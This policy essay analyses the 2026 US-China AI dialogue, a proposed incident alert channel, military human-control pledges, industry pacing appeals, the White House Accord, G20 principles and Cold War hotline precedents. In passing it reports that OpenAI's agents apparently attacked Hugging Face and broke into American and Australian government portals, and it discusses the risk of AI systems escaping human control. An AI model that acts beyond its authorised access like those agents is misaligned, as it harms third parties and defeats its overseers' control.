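The United States and China agreed to set up a channel, but nothing they published legally obliges either of them to use it. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel, how serious an incident would have to be to trigger an alert, and what should happen afterward, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

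The channel's usefulness also depends on what each government knows. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. Before then, American officials could not have used the channel to warn anyone about those agents unless they had traced the attack themselves. The United States had no national law requiring companies to report serious incidents quickly, and such a law would make the channel much more useful.

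### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November Bessent described his aims for the dialogue in more detail. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

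Sharing test methods is useful but risky, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen also shows which steps are hardest for an attacker. The two sides could avoid most of this risk by sharing how they run and score a test while keeping the questions secret.

Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the next round of talks take up the more ambitious subject of what developers must do before they release a system. If the governments only compare methods, companies in both countries remain free to ignore them. An agreement on duties would require each government to regulate its own developers, although it could do so through its own laws.

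United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the round took place. They may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. The newspaper also reported that the two teams had originally agreed to meet in the fourth quarter, which gave them until the end of December.

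Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi said their countries should coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump told the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

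The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

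Bessent also said that AI should not independently authorize major military operations, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This is a much weaker rule than requiring human involvement in "any" decision. Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile because a sailor would react too slowly. The weaker rule would allow these guns, but the stricter one might forbid them.

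Centrum.cz also asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Even confirming each strike may achieve little under time pressure, because an officer who has to approve 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each, hardly enough to question a machine's recommendation. The other side also could not easily check what the officer did, and TechRadar reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

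Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. He wanted researchers to develop concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. The United States and China could do this in their talks without giving up any weapon or model.

### Appeals from the industry and the White House Accord

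By the time Xi arrived in Washington, some of the people building frontier AI were asking for help to slow down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Staff at AI companies made their own appeal in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

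A company can take Amodei's first step alone because an evaluator is a small burden compared with losing its lead. The second step requires rivals to act together, which is risky under American competition law because an agreement between competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel. Companies would probably need the government's approval. They would also need some assurance about Chinese developers, so the second step depends partly on Amodei's third.

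Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Like OpenAI's two-week pause in August, Meta's delay shows that a company can stop briefly on its own, but not that it would accept a long pause.

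Trump responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The accord covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A few days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

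The accord comes closest to Amodei's first step. It lets an outside auditor find that a company has ignored its own rules, which most earlier pledges did not. But auditing a company's controls does not slow the company down. The accord is also purely American, so companies had just as much reason to worry about Chinese competition after signing as before. By contrast, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai had signed the voluntary commitments at Seoul in 2024.

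It is unclear how much these appeals influenced the talks with China, because they came less than two weeks before Xi's visit and the incidents over the summer had already given both governments a reason to talk. The appeals did not persuade Trump to accept binding limits. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported.

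In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who had co-written the proposal to deter rivals from building superintelligence, published an essay on the risk of losing control of AI. He wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to VOA. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump could veto such a law, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

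### The American request to the G20

The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so it has most of the governments that a serious agreement on frontier AI would need. The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and invited ministers to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Before the meeting, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

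Stan called this a procedural argument because the United States was opposing the bodies that might write rules instead of proposing rules it preferred. A country could accept the request and still regulate its own companies strictly. But common rules need a body to collect evidence and update technical limits between summits. Without one, governments would have to start again whenever a new danger appeared.

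Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The ministers nevertheless reached consensus on a joint statement and a set of principles, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it "a historic moment of unity".

In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". This wording leaves room for disagreement because the first phrase suits the Trump administration, while the second lets other countries keep discussing AI at the UN, possibly including proposals for a new body.

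The G20 ministers' joint statement supports "sector-specific, risk-based approaches". MeriTalk interpreted the agreement as favouring existing sector rules over new requirements. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reported that ministers had urged countries not to introduce rules that hinder innovation. But the EU also describes its AI Act as risk-based, and few governments think their own laws hinder innovation, so European ministers could agree to both points without planning to change the Act.

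The G20 cannot compel its members, but Stan noted that governments cite its texts when they act at home. A sentence in a G20 text favouring light regulation could therefore help companies that oppose a new national law.

The G20's own history is an argument against the American request. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks to the world's financial system but cannot bind governments. In the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, the board's chair told finance ministers that cyber risk driven by AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability. A similar body for frontier AI could collect incident reports and warn governments without any power over American companies.

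The G20 leaders' summit was due at Trump's golf resort in Miami on 14 and 15 December, so in early December only the preparations were known. The United States had reduced 16 working groups to four tracks and made AI and other new technologies one of the summit's three main subjects, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). It had not invited the heads of the IMF and the World Bank, who normally attend, according to HuffPost's *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20*.

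Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami. Sources quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) said in July that Washington had stripped much of the substance from the summit's agenda and saw the event mainly as a setting for that meeting. If they were right, the most important AI discussion at the G20 would be between the United States and China alone.

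### Two countries or many

A deal between two countries is easier to reach than one among 20. If each government independently had a 90% chance of accepting a proposed text, two governments would both accept it 81% of the time, but 20 would all accept it only about 12% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so the actual difference is smaller, but large groups often agree only after removing whatever any member dislikes. The ministers in Chapel Hill reached consensus in two days on a text that required very little of them.

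An agreement between the United States and China would still cover most frontier AI. It would not require a new agency, which would need a budget and have officials whom other governments might try to influence. Bessent and He already met regularly about trade and could add AI to the agenda at once. These are strong reasons to begin with two countries when sharing warnings about urgent dangers.

Other countries can still be harmed. Veja reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal as well as American government sites. Australia is not a party to the channel, and nothing the two governments announced would require either to warn it.

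Countries could set up more two-way channels, but the number needed rises quickly. Ten countries need 45 channels to connect every pair, and all 193 UN members would need 18,528. If each member reported to one central office, 193 links would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency acts as such a central office under the nuclear accident treaty adopted after Chernobyl, passing warnings on to governments.

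Disputes about other subjects may also harm the AI dialogue, which is part of the trade talks and could stop if they collapse. The trade truce between the two countries was due to expire on 10 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that in late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, while China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting certain minerals to the United States by only two months. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also pointed to new American restrictions on AI chips.

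This has happened to other channels. China cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume them only in November 2023. A treaty does not fully prevent this, because a government can withdraw or stop cooperating. But withdrawing usually requires notice and a public explanation, whereas an official can let an informal dialogue lapse by not arranging the next meeting.

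Voluntary and bilateral arrangements also let each side decide how fast to develop AI. The two governments were cooperating on accidents, but they were also competing to build the systems that might cause them. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to preserve their lead, and the Commerce Department was tightening controls on China's use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

A defender of the administration can answer that no agreement on limits was available in 2026, and that smaller steps build trust. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says the two countries might want to start with something "relatively easy". He was recommending farm trade over AI, but the same reasoning favours incident warnings over limits on training. This is a good reason to start with the channel,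 but it does little to justify asking the G20 not to build anything else, since the channel does not prevent other countries from setting up their own body.

### What the Cold War hotlines achieved

The nearest precedent for the AI channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders could take many hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963. It carried written messages by teleprinter, because speech is easier to misunderstand.

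In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft it was sending were going to help the ship. Without that explanation, Soviet commanders who saw the aircraft might have thought the United States was joining the war.

An AI incident could create the same kind of confusion. Suppose agents running on American servers attack a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that the US government ordered it. A denial would barely change that estimate, since a guilty government would deny it too. But suppose American officials quickly send technical records that help stop the attack. If they would do this after 90% of accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks, the probability that the attack was deliberate falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%. The channel is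 much more valuable if the two sides agree beforehand on what evidence an alert should contain.

Their armed forces have already done something similar for encounters between ships and aircraft. Officers met in Shanghai in November to review how well both sides were following shared rules of behaviour at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A captain who knows these rules can tell a routine approach from a threatening one. The two governments had published no comparable rules for AI.

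The Moscow hotline did not limit weapons. The Soviet Union's stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. A hotline reduces the risk that one side will misread the other, but it doesn't make the weapons less dangerous. The AI channel has the same weakness, which matters more for loss of control. Unlike a nuclear missile, an AI system could act on its own, and a warning about one that nobody can stop may come too late to help.

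In 1971 the two superpowers went further and signed an agreement requiring each to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized incident that could detonate one of its nuclear weapons and create a risk of war. It took effect on signature, without a Senate vote, and set up no international agency. A similar agreement on AI incidents would make the warnings a legal duty, but like the 1971 agreement it would leave limits to separate negotiations. The first limits on long-range nuclear missiles came in 1972, nine years after the hotline.
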